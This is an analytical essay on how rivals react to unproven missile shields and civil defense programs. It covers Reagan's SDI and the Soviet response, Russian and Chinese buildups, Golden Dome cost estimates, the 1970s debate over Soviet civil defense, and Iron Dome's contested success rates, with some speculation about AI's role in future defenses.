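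*The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) lists eight American programs against long-range missiles since the 1950s, most of them never fully deployed, so there are plenty of cases for testing whether rivals react to a shield before it works. The United States itself reacted to an incomplete shield in the 1960s, when it developed MIRVs to overwhelm a Soviet system that never spread beyond Moscow.

A rival's buildup after a shield is announced may still have other causes. The evidence that the shield prompted it is stronger if the new weapons are suited to beating a shield, and stronger still if the rival drops them once the shield looks unlikely.

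### What the Soviet files contain

On March 23, 1983, Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It was meant to develop lasers and other weapons, many of them based in space, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses, which they thought Moscow would value mainly for stopping an American retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike.

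Historians know unusually well what the Soviet Union did next. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs it from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry.

The Soviet Union at first did very little in response to Reagan's missile-defense plan. The commission that supervised its weapons industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none of them related to the plan. A panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers also had reason to doubt the plan because they had given up on a large missile-defense laser of their own in 1978.

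Yet on July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two enormous research programs. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, and SK-1000 covered space-based weapons and anti-satellite weapons. The programs were meant to make the country ready by 1995 to build a multilayered shield if it needed one. So the Soviet Union responded to a shield that its own experts thought was at least 15 years away.

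Most of the projects in the two programs already existed, which makes the programs weaker evidence of a reaction to SDI. SK-1000's best-known weapon, an anti-satellite laser called Skif, dated from 1976. The program also took in the Mir space station and nearly every rocket and satellite then in development, probably because the design bureaus expected steadier funding under an anti-SDI label. Reagan's speech gave the Soviet arms industry a good argument for things it already wanted to build. Soviet officials also worried in 1985 that the United States might stop observing the SALT II limits on offensive weapons.

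By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted an arms agreement more than a laser in orbit, and officials canceled the Skif experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft launched that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

The Soviets put more thought into getting past an American shield than into copying one. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan offered to share the technology but refused to limit the program. Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat it, and by the following July it had a detailed list:

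- Missile engines that burned out sooner would leave interceptors less time.
- A missile that spun as it climbed would spread a laser's heat over its whole surface.
- A missile with five to ten small second stages in place of one large one would turn into a swarm while it was still rising.
- Cheap interceptors fired from the ground would destroy the shield's satellites.

Most of this used proven technology and cost relatively little.

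The Soviet Union reacted to Reagan's shield mostly by planning. It never deployed the missile measures on the list, which were contingency plans in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Podvig thinks that simply having these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI and to go ahead with cuts in offensive weapons.

Podvig finds no sign in the documents that SDI helped end the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a race it could not afford, as the program's admirers claim. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but the expensive projects were older than SDI, and most of the new ones never got beyond research. The prospect of a shield also did not persuade the Soviets that ballistic missiles were a bad investment, and they started several programs to help their missiles get through.

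He also thinks the outcome depended on diplomacy. If the talks had failed, the Soviet Union could have deployed its anti-satellite weapons and improved missiles, which would have made the balance less stable whether or not Reagan's lasers ever worked.

### "So listen now"

The next American shield, the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, was much smaller. On March 1, 2018, Vladimir Putin showed the Russian parliament videos of new nuclear weapons. He said Russia was creating them in response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the defenses that followed. "Nobody wanted to listen to us," he complained. "So listen now." RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* has the text with notes by its journalists.

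In 2001 Putin said that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not threaten Russia. By 2018 the number and quality of American interceptors were growing, while the 2010 New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Putin warned that year that if Russia did nothing, eventually "all of our missiles could simply be intercepted." The United States had 44 interceptors, far too few to stop 1,550 warheads, so if Putin meant what he said, he was reacting to what the shield might become.

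The weapons fit that explanation. Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, has a short boost phase and can approach over the South Pole. Avangard is a glide vehicle that swerves on its way down. The other weapons included a nuclear-powered cruise missile with almost unlimited range and an underwater drone that can cross an ocean. Against a country with no defenses, an ordinary ballistic missile would do the same job with much less trouble.

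Avangard has a longer history than Putin acknowledged. He insisted that the new weapons were not Soviet leftovers, and said that Russia had first tested the gliding system in exercises in 2004. According to Podvig, the vehicle tested that February was Albatros, which Soviet designers had proposed in 1987 to get past Reagan's shield and had flown twice in 1990. The same basic project seems to have been a response to two American shields, one of which was never built. This makes the Soviet episode less reassuring, because a weapon planned as a contingency against a shield can remain in development after the shield is abandoned.

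Putin also had reasons unrelated to interceptors. He was running for re-election that month. "This is an election speech he was making," Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, said in the institute's *'Now you will listen'* (2018). He pointed out that Russia and the United States had each been able to overwhelm the other's defenses for decades.

Russia also had to replace worn-out Soviet missiles whatever the Americans did, and Sarmat was one of the replacements. The State Department's spokeswoman, quoted in DW's *Putin pledges stronger Russia in election run-up*, replied that Russia had been developing destabilizing weapons for more than a decade. That is probably true, but those weapons could still have been a response to the American withdrawal, which had happened almost 16 years earlier.

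Russia did not add deployed warheads. In February 2018, the United States and Russia both declared that they were within the New START limits. The shield may have influenced the kinds of weapons Russia built, but it did not push their number past those limits. No archive like Kataev's is open for these years, so accounts of Russian motives rely mostly on what officials chose to say.

### China's smaller arsenal

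A small shield matters more to a country with few warheads. Suppose China had 200 warheads that could reach the United States, and an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, leaving 20. If the United States fired four of its 44 interceptors at each warhead, it could engage 11, more than half of the retaliation. If Russia had 1,500 warheads, 150 would survive the same strike, and a shield that could engage 11 of them would hardly matter. China therefore had a better reason than Russia to react to the system in Alaska, and a simple way to react was to build more warheads.

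China has been expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly. Mark Schneider, in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026), cites Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 operational warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit, so it can come from a direction that American radars and interceptors don't face.

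The timing of China's buildup fits less well with the idea that it was reacting to American missile defenses. China's arsenal has tripled since 2020, according to *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research organization. By 2020 the American interceptors had been in Alaska for about 16 years. Missile fields take time to plan, and Chinese officials had complained about American defenses throughout, but if China had mainly feared those interceptors, it could have acted sooner.

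Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton think China is expanding its arsenal because it wants economic and military dominance, citing its intentions toward Taiwan. A larger arsenal would also make it harder for the United States to threaten China in a war over the island, whether or not the United States had a shield. Missile defense was probably one of several reasons for the buildup, but the public evidence does not show how important it was.

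### Golden Dome

Until 2025 the United States could say that its shield was meant only to stop accidental launches and attacks from countries like North Korea. *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), President Trump's executive order of January 27, dropped that restriction. It called for a defense, including interceptors in space, against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries".

It also called for ways to destroy missiles before launch. Having both a shield and the means to destroy missiles on the ground is what tempted Country A to strike first. Trump directed that the United States guarantee its own second strike but gave rivals no such assurance about theirs.

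Trump justified his missile defense program by citing the new delivery systems that rivals had developed over the previous 40 years. Putin had presented weapons of that kind as his reply to American defenses. Each president described his own program as a response to the other side, and both may have been partly right. This is roughly what McNamara meant by an action-reaction phenomenon.

Nobody outside the program knows exactly what it will contain. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with roughly the capabilities Trump had ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors make up about 60 percent of that cost.

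A year earlier, Trump first put the cost at $175 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Guetlein has since raised that figure to $185 billion over ten years. The CBO's estimate works out to $60 billion per year, about three times Guetlein's $18.5 billion.

The two estimates may also describe different shields. CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to engage about ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. Guetlein says outsiders don't understand the design. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

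In a speech on September 17, 2026, Guetlein gave the first public details of how the Pentagon plans to carry out the order. By 2028 it will connect existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and against a "coercive decapitation" strike. By 2035 it will add new technologies such as lasers and better sensors.

The Space Force is running a contest to develop the space-based interceptors, with prizes totaling about $3.2 billion. Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests. In 2027 they must show that they can fly an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will get $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. Large production contracts would come only afterward, and Congress may not pay for everything. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide $18 billion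 that Trump had requested for Golden Dome.

The first stage looks much like the limited defense that earlier presidents wanted. Russian and Chinese missile designers have to worry about the second, because it has no obvious upper limit. New missiles take about as long to develop as new shields. Podvig notes that most of the Soviet countermeasures of 1987 would have had to wait for the next generation of missiles, in the mid-1990s. A country that starts work only when the shield is finished may have no counter to it for years.

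### The reaction so far

China and Russia objected to Golden Dome before it had a design. Their joint statement called it "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of rejecting the connection between offensive and defensive strategic arms. Tom Karako, who directs the missile defense project at CSIS, read from the statement in CSIS's panel discussion *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025) and said that Moscow and Beijing seemed to know more about the design than Congress did.

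Weapons that exist because of Golden Dome are harder to find. In *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, Facini and Stewart (2025) connect it with two Russian weapons demonstrations in fall 2025, which they treat as a glimpse of what an ambitious shield would provoke. But Putin had already shown videos of both weapons, the nuclear-powered cruise missile and the underwater drone, in 2018. At most, Golden Dome affected when he displayed them and how much he publicized them. China's buildup was also well under way before Trump signed the Golden Dome order.

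The most likely quick response is to put more warheads on existing missiles. New START expired in February 2026, so the United States and Russia no longer have a legal limit on deployed warheads. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complains that the Trump administration promised a new era of arms control but has not engaged constructively with Russia or China.

Lamb and Grego think Russia may now add warheads to make sure it can overwhelm an American shield. That would be cheap if Russia's costs are similar to America's. In 2020, as Schneider notes, CBO estimated that the Pentagon could raise its deployed force to 3,500 warheads for about $100 million, because the warheads were already in storage. For a similar amount, Russia could offset much of a trillion-dollar shield, and it would spend less than the price of five of the 7,800 satellites in CBO's version of that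 shield.

Even then, the cause would be hard to identify. Schneider wants the United States to load more warheads onto its own missiles because of the Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals. If it did, Russia would have a reason besides the shield to do the same, and its officials could cite either one.

### Would they have built anyway?

Many supporters of Golden Dome think the argument has cause and effect backward. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* presents the American program as a response to rivals' growing arsenals. Heather Williams, a nuclear specialist on the CSIS panel, said that Russia and China had been building up for at least a decade while the United States had not. Karako expected Golden Dome to be limited and stabilizing, since a shield against everything is impossible.

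Swope and Dalton go further, arguing that strategic stability depends on rivals who want a balance, and that neither Russia nor China does. In their view, even an imperfect shield might make either country hesitate before attacking. They concede that both may build weapons to get around it and protect their second strike, but don't consider this a good reason to stop, because other countries are also trying to defeat American stealth aircraft and nobody proposes giving those up.

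The comparison with stealth leaves out the main danger. If a rival builds 1,000 extra warheads in response to a shield and the shield fails, the United States faces a worse war than it would have without the shield, whereas a rival that learns to detect a stealth bomber only makes the bomber less useful.

Supporters have a stronger case that the buildups would have happened anyway. Russia would have replaced its old missiles, and China would probably have enlarged its arsenal, even if the United States had never built an interceptor. But this explains why the new weapons exist better than it explains their design. An oceangoing nuclear drone is an odd choice against a country that cannot stop an ordinary missile. Prestige may be part of the reason, and glide vehicles have other uses, but the simplest explanation is that the designers were thinking about future defenses.

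The record therefore best supports a modest version of Lamb and Grego's claim. Rivals do react to shields that don't work yet, mostly by keeping options open and choosing weapons that could get past a better shield. There is less evidence that an unproven shield alone is enough to cause a large increase in warheads.

### An AI shield that exists only on paper

Golden Dome's managers are already counting on AI to make it affordable. The Congressional Budget Office says the strategic effects of such a system are "unclear because they hinge on an adversary's perception" and on how the adversary responds (quoted in *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A rival is likely to be especially bad at judging unproven software.

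Soviet leaders calmed down about SDI after their experts, who had built lasers themselves and knew how hard it was, had studied what it could do. A country with AI about as good as America's could make a similar judgment by trying to sort warheads from decoys itself. A country several years behind could not tell whether an American claim was a bluff, and it would have the most to fear if the claim were true.

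AI could also give a rival less time to decide whether to respond to a shield. If a country with a large lead in AI could build one in three to five years, as Pimpale expects, a rival that needs ten years to develop a new missile would have to start before the shield had passed its first serious test. The rival could still watch for interceptors, since thousands would have to go into orbit. But once a few thousand were in orbit for use against North Korea, better software might suddenly make them much more dangerous to the rival, and satellite photographs would not show the change.

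A rival would not need good AI to respond. Instead of matching Reagan's planned lasers, the Soviet Union turned to decoys, faster-burning missile engines and ways to attack satellites. A country that is losing the AI race could do much the same, or just load more warheads onto its missiles. Those extra warheads would still be aimed at the shield owner's cities even if the owner found out years later that its software could not tell a warhead from a balloon, as it might.

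## Why did Soviet civil defense alarm Americans?

A country can also reduce the damage from retaliation by sheltering or evacuating its people, without intercepting any warheads. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had a large civil defense program, which trained civilians for a nuclear attack, built shelters and planned to evacuate cities. Several prominent Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. Others thought the program reflected ordinary caution in a country that Germany had invaded in 1941, and doubted that it would work.

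### Cellars and collective farms

Soviet civil defense belonged to the Ministry of Defense and had a full-time staff of more than 100,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a 1979 study by a research office of the U.S. Congress. Some training was compulsory for everyone. The CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) reported that the country was on its sixth compulsory course since 1955.

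The Soviet Union planned to evacuate most city dwellers. Each had a place on a particular collective farm, and the farmers had lists of the people they would take in. Planners wanted the evacuees at least 40 kilometers from the city. Those who found no protection from fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, would dig their own shelters.

Blast shelters in the cities were mainly for the people the state needed most. The agency's 1978 assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense*, found enough space in hardened command posts for about 110,000 officials, virtually the entire leadership. Shelters at important factories could hold 12 to 24 percent of the work force. In total, blast shelters could hold at least 10 to 20 percent of city dwellers, including those workers.

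Soviet doctrine also called for spreading industry out and protecting machinery from blast and fire. The CIA saw little sign of either.

### The alarm

Leon Gouré, an American specialist on the Soviet Union, began writing about Soviet civil defense in the early 1960s and published *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* in 1976. Commenting on his early work, *Time* observed that most of the evidence for a thorough Soviet effort was a large volume of pamphlets, charts and decrees. A Soviet newspaper admitted that some trainees looked bored and sat near the exit, while others told their instructors that there was no place to hide from an atomic explosion.

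By 1976 the Pentagon was worried too. NZPA's *Big budget for Soviet shelters* reported a speech in which John Davis, the head of the Pentagon's civil preparedness agency, said the Soviets were spending more than $1 billion a year on civil defense, ten times as much as the United States. He thought they hoped to hold casualties to 5 percent.

T. K. Jones, a manager at Boeing, estimated in 1977 that an American attack would kill only 2 percent of the Soviet population, about five million people, if the Soviets carried out their evacuation plan and dug hasty shelters. Boeing had also tested methods like those in Soviet manuals for protecting machinery, and concluded that factories might repair their equipment and resume production early. When Jones testified to Congress in November 1976, Senator John Tower said he was less concerned about a nuclear war itself than about the "strategic and diplomatic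 leverage" that an ability to survive one would give Moscow. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977) records the exchange.

Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator and deputy secretary of defense, had worked out how the Soviets might use such leverage. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a biography of him, describes the idea behind his January 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*. The Soviets evacuate or shelter their city dwellers, then destroy America's land-based missiles in a counterforce strike. The president can either surrender, saving about 100 million lives, or fire the surviving missiles at half-empty Soviet cities, after which the Soviets destroy full American ones. Surrender was extremely unlikely, but Nitze thought the scenario's plausibility alone would make the Soviets bolder in every lesser dispute.

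The first-strike argument against missile shields also applies to civil defense shelters, since they too could reduce the deaths from retaliation. In July 1976 Nitze told Jimmy Carter, soon to be elected president, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Carter's other advisers objected that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting.

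That same year the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts called Team B examine the agency's raw intelligence and write a rival estimate. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, wrote in the group's report that the agency had failed to see how threatening Soviet aims were. He made a similar case in a July 1977 *Commentary* essay, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He argued that a country that had lost some 20 million people in World War II might not find tens of millions of deaths as unacceptable as Americans would. That October, according to The Harvard Crimson (1977), he predicted that the Soviets would lead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

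Pipes had evidence from Soviet officers, who wrote about surviving a nuclear war even in journals that foreigners were not meant to see. The CIA's *Civil Defense in a Missile/Nuclear War* (1976) is a translation of a secret 1965 article by Marshal Vasily Chuikov on the strategic role of civil defense. But Chuikov ran the civil defense program, so he had reason to call it important.

The people raising the alarm were also less independent of one another than they appeared. Jones had been Nitze's assistant and had compiled the missile comparisons in Nitze's article, and Nitze served on Team B. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

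### Five million dead, or 85 million

Most of the rebuttals came in 1978. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journalist Fred Kaplan called Soviet civil defense a myth. The CIA published its assessment in July, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small agency that favored arms limits, published a much more dismissive one in December. The subject was sensitive inside the government. The CIA's *Release of 'The Soviet Civil Defense Program' as Unclassified* (1977) includes a memo warning that State Department officials were trying to stop an earlier public paper.

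Both camps could find support in the CIA's assessment. The agency thought the worst attack could kill or injure well over 100 million Soviet citizens, but that civil defense could cut this to "the low tens of millions" with a week to prepare. It also found apathy and bureaucratic trouble, and thought nothing could prevent massive damage to industry.

A classified interagency study also estimated deaths. Samuel Huntington, the political scientist who led it for the National Security Council, summarized its findings for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Those findings appear below with Boeing's and ACDA's. Boeing's percentages are converted using a Soviet population of about 260 million.

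| Estimate | What the Soviets manage to do | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Evacuate as planned and dig shelters | about 5 million |
| Boeing | Walk out of the cities for a day and dig shelters | about 10 million |
| Boeing | Evacuate as planned, without fallout protection | about 21 million |
| Boeing | Walk out of the cities for a day, without shelters | about 70 million |
| Interagency study | Evacuate as planned, mid-1980s | 25 to 55 million |
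| ACDA | Evacuate | 25 to 35 million |
| ACDA | Evacuate, but the United States targets the evacuees | about 50 million |
| ACDA | Evacuate, but the United States also uses its reserve weapons and explodes them at ground level | 70 to 85 million |

Boeing's estimates range from 5 million to 70 million deaths, so the company and its critics disagreed more about how people would behave than about how nuclear weapons kill them. In tests by the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, American families with tools and instructions dug adequate shelters in 24 to 36 hours. But Soviet families might have had to dig in frozen ground or mud. ACDA assumed that a third to two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout.

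ACDA's highest estimates of Soviet deaths assume that the United States would target people who had evacuated the cities. On that assumption, it could still kill enough of them, but a president might not give the order. Nitze doubted that a president would retaliate at all.

Officials were most alarmed by the comparison between the two countries. *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* reported that about half of Americans would survive the first effects of a major nuclear war in the mid-1980s, against about 85 percent of Soviet citizens (both figures are midpoints of wide ranges). Yet the same study expected 60 to 80 percent of Soviet citizens to survive even if they stayed in their cities. Taking the midpoint again, 20 of the 35 percentage points between the countries did not depend on evacuation. The congressional study on Atomic Archive attributes the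 lower Soviet losses mainly to the smaller explosive power of American weapons and the larger share of Soviet citizens living in the countryside.

Spending figures were also misleading. Officials said copying the Soviet program in the United States would cost about $2 billion a year, but three-quarters of that would go to personnel, who cost far more in America. A government estimate put the actual Soviet cost in 1976 at about 400 million rubles. The CIA's earlier *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* put civil defense at one or two percent of Soviet military spending. Analysts who worked from Soviet publications and informants thought shelter construction alone cost about 2 billion rubles a year. They also thought the likely target cities had shelter space for 50 to 60 percent of their people, several times the CIA's minimum estimate.

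The optimists' case was weakest on industry. ACDA called attempts to protect factories above ground futile. That may have been too strong, because protected machines could force an attacker to use more weapons or accept less damage. But the interagency study estimated that a major war would damage 70 to 90 percent of each country's targeted industry whatever civil defense did. Millions of evacuees might return from the collective farms to find no work, medicine or electricity. Some officials thought a large surviving population would slow recovery by using up the remaining food, while others considered people a country's most basic resource. Huntington conceded that any judgment about the world 30 days after the war was "90 percent conjecture".

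### What Carter's advisers decided

The advisers argued for two hours on August 3, 1978. The National Security Council's *Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1978) records that Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, expected a seven-day evacuation to halve Soviet casualties and digging shelters to halve them again. But during roughly the first day and a half of the evacuation, an American strike could kill slightly more people than if they had stayed home. Huntington's study found that an attack halfway through the evacuation would kill 30 million more people than an attack after it was complete.

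Spurgeon Keeny, ACDA's deputy director, pointed out that an evacuation would also warn the United States. The CIA thought two million people an hour would leave, though some of those present doubted that satellites would detect the exodus. Harold Brown, now defense secretary, said that American forces could reach high alert within 48 hours. In *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, an Army War College paper, Weinstein (1983) also points out that an evacuation would give warning.

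The timing of an evacuation is a serious problem for Nitze's scenario. If a Soviet leader emptied the cities before a first strike, fewer people would be exposed to American retaliation, but the retaliation would be larger, because the warning would let the United States ready more bombers and send more submarines to sea. If he delayed the evacuation to preserve surprise, most of his people would be at home when the American warheads arrived.

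Brzezinski was more worried about a crisis that stopped short of war. If the Soviets left their cities in good order and Americans fled theirs in panic, he said, the president's bargaining position would suffer badly. Keeny replied that evacuation would make no difference in a crisis. Brown did not believe Soviet civil defense would work, but he thought an American option to evacuate was worth $100 million.

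Brzezinski also wanted the next round of arms talks to restrict civil defense, as the first round had restricted ABM systems. He argued that if the Soviets refused to cut theirs back, it would be a sure sign they were serious about fighting a nuclear war. Brown rejected this.

Carter's response was small. He signed a policy directive, PD-41, which gave reasons for civil defense but set no budget. In a draft of the policy, the National Security Council had proposed to save more lives if war came and to make it harder for the Soviets to coerce the United States in a crisis. Carter had not approved the $2 billion program that newspapers reported, as Brzezinski reminded him that December in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. The civil defense budget was $96.5 million, and Brown wanted to add about $40 million. Brzezinski urged an increase of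 at least $20 million, partly for the impression it would make on the Soviets.

In November, Radio Moscow told its English-speaking listeners that friendship with the Soviet Union, "not bomb shelters", was the only real safety for Americans. Six months earlier, a Soviet civil defense magazine had told Soviet readers that no weapon could ever exist without a defense against it.

The Reagan administration went further than Carter's, at least on paper. In 1982, the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* called civil defense "an essential ingredient of our nuclear deterrent forces". Soviet officials had long held much the same view, and some Americans had taken that view as evidence of a Soviet plan to win a nuclear war. Jones, by then a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that everybody would survive if there were enough shovels to go around.

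### What the archives added

Historians could not check any of this against Soviet files until the Soviet Union collapsed. Edward Geist, who also argues that AI may help countries hide their missiles, used American, Russian and Ukrainian archives to compare the two programs in *Armageddon Insurance* (2019). He concludes that both superpowers tried to prepare their societies for nuclear war and mostly failed, and that each program reflected its own country's preoccupations and blind spots.

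His verdict supports the skeptics' view that the program would not have worked. It also suggests that they would have been wrong to dismiss it as pure show, since the Soviets did try. But the program's failure does not by itself prove that Soviet leaders never counted on it, since they could have wrongly believed it would work.

The Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986 tested Soviet civil defense in a real emergency. Officials waited about a day and a half before evacuating Pripyat, a city of nearly 50,000 people next to the plant, and then buses emptied it in an afternoon. In 1978 the CIA had written that the critical decision for Soviet leaders would be whether to evacuate, and at Chernobyl that decision took much longer than the evacuation itself. But evacuating one small city in peacetime is weak evidence of how well the Soviets could have evacuated Moscow and Leningrad at once.

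### One program, two readings

Much of the dispute arose because people treated Soviet evacuation plans as proof that the Soviets could carry them out. A list assigning Leningrad families to farms did not show that the city could be evacuated. At the August meeting, Keeny insisted that the Soviets had never practiced an evacuation. An intelligence officer answered that Moscow had held a major civil defense exercise in April and that parts of other cities held them often. Neither could show what would happen if a whole city tried to leave in winter.

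Pipes and his allies also inferred intentions from doctrine. Officers in any country write about winning, because planning for war is their job. Friel (2012) repeats the claim of Pipes and Gouré that the Soviets had a war-winning doctrine by the mid-1960s, but adds that this did not necessarily mean they were planning an attack. Soviet leaders also had domestic reasons for civil defense. The CIA's 1969 report found that they were worried about liberal influences and were using it to instill patriotism and discipline. Compulsory lectures on fallout served that purpose whether or not they would help anyone survive.

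A cautious country and an aggressive one would both want shelters, so finding shelters did not help Americans tell which kind they faced. Brzezinski's proposed test has this flaw, because a government that only feared an American attack would also have refused to give up its shelters. Even analysts who stressed the growth of shelter construction in the 1970s offered two explanations for it. Shelters suited both a surprise first strike, which leaves no time to evacuate, and a crisis that escalated too quickly for people to leave.

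Soviet factories were better evidence of what the government expected. A government that seriously expected to win a nuclear war and recover from it would have moved or protected its industry, and the interagency study found that the Soviets were doing this slowly or not at all. This weakens the case that they expected to win and recover, though not decisively, since moving a steel mill is expensive for any government.

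### Power grids, vaccines and food stocks

A country might one day use AI to reroute electricity around wrecked power stations, make vaccines within weeks and manage food reserves. A rival could ask the same question about these systems that Nitze asked about Soviet shelters. But they would also be useful in peacetime, so their owner would have an innocent reason to build them. The United States put civil defense and peacetime disaster relief under a single agency in 1979, and Brzezinski told Carter that plans for evacuating cities might be needed after a nuclear power plant accident. Peacetime uses would give a rival more reason to think such systems were harmless, but would also make it harder to find out if they weren't.

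How quickly a defense takes effect could matter more than the systems themselves. The Soviet program needed about a week of very conspicuous activity to reach full effect. According to the congressional study on Atomic Archive, an evacuation might provoke an attack, while quieter preparations would be ambiguous. AI systems that were always running would spare their owner from having to evacuate its cities in a crisis, but its rival would lose a week's warning.

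The 1970s are a poor guide to how strongly a rival would react. The United States had satellites, a large and well-protected arsenal, and officials who could openly disagree, and after years of alarm its defense secretary asked for only an extra $40 million. A weaker or more secretive state might do much more. The episode also concerned nuclear attack, and better management offers limited protection there because no software can keep a factory standing under a direct hit. AI might protect a society from disease or sabotage far better than cellars could protect it from warheads, so a rival would have more reason to take the protection seriously.

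In 1978, some officials worried less about how the other side would view civil defense than about its effect on their own leaders, who might take greater risks under the illusion that they could limit the damage from a nuclear war. A president whose planning software predicted that 90 percent of Americans would survive might make the same mistake, particularly if the software had learned about evacuations mostly from written plans.

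## What did effective air defense change for Israel?

No country has fought a nuclear war while protected by missile defenses, so we have no direct evidence of whether protected leaders take bigger risks. Israel's wars provide the best indirect evidence. Since 2011, its enemies have fired many thousands of rockets and missiles at it, and its air defenses have stopped a large share of the dangerous ones.

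### Letting most rockets fall

Israel deployed the first battery of Iron Dome, its defense against short-range rockets, in March 2011. Each battery has a radar, a computer and several launchers, as The Conversation explains. The computer predicts where a rocket will land, and the battery fires an interceptor only if that is a populated area or an important site. An Israeli military spokesman said in The Algemeiner's *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* (2012) that all this has to happen within 15 to 30 seconds.

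Ignoring rockets headed for unpopulated areas saves many interceptors because rockets from Gaza are so inaccurate. In the 2014 war with Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, the Israeli military counted 2,881 rockets that had reached Israel by August 4. Of these, 2,187 landed outside populated areas without being intercepted. Identifying the dangerous rockets is fairly easy because they are unguided, so their paths show where they will land. This method would not work against an ICBM's decoys, which follow the same path as the warhead.

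Israel has other systems for bigger missiles. The details in this table come mostly from Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*

| System | Main targets | Altitude of interception | Reported price of one interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | Short-range rockets and shells | Low | Up to about $100,000 |
| David's Sling | Aircraft, short-range ballistic missiles | Up to 15 km | $1 million |
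| Arrow-2 | Medium-range ballistic missiles | About 10 to 50 km | $3 million |
| Arrow-3 | Medium-range ballistic missiles | Above about 100 km | $2 million to $4 million |

Arrow-2 may still intercept a missile that gets past Arrow-3. Israel is small enough that Arrow-2 batteries at two or three sites can cover its whole population. Since 2024 the United States has reinforced these layers with warships and THAAD, an Army system that stops ballistic missiles late in their flight.

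Much of Iron Dome's operation is automatic, but it is unclear how much of it uses AI. *The Iron Dome System*, by the Israeli research group Alma Center, describes continual improvements to the command software and to the algorithms that detect threats and guide interceptors, but there is little public evidence that these algorithms use machine learning. Operators can also overrule the system, and in 2014 they used it contrary to the official launching policy about 65 times.

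### Ninety percent of what?

Iron Dome's success rate in 2014 was 92, 83 or 20 percent, depending on which rockets and shells are counted. It reportedly stopped 92 percent of the 799 rockets and mortar shells it engaged during the whole war. By the military's count up to August 4, it stopped 83 percent of the rockets that threatened populated areas and 20 percent of all rockets that reached Israel.

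All three figures assume that the military could tell when an interceptor had destroyed a warhead. Theodore Postol, a missile expert at MIT, did not believe it could. An interceptor that only damages a rocket's casing may leave the warhead to fall and explode. After studying photographs, videos and insurance claims, Postol put the real success rate below 5 percent, according to JTA (2014). He credited Israel's low casualties to shelters, early warning and the small size of Hamas's rockets. Tucker (2014), in *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated*, reported that Postol considered the official 90 percent figure tantamount to fraud. Richard Lloyd, another critic who worked from images, estimated 30 to 40 percent. Defenders of the system replied that the military had much better images than the amateur ones the critics used.

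Michael Armstrong, who teaches operations research at Brock University in Canada, found a way to check without pictures whether interceptors work. Shelters protect only people, but interceptors also protect buildings, so if interceptors work, each arriving rocket should lead to fewer property insurance claims than it did before Iron Dome. In *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*, Armstrong used the earlier wars in Lebanon in 2006 and Gaza in 2008–09 for comparison and adjusted for warhead size.

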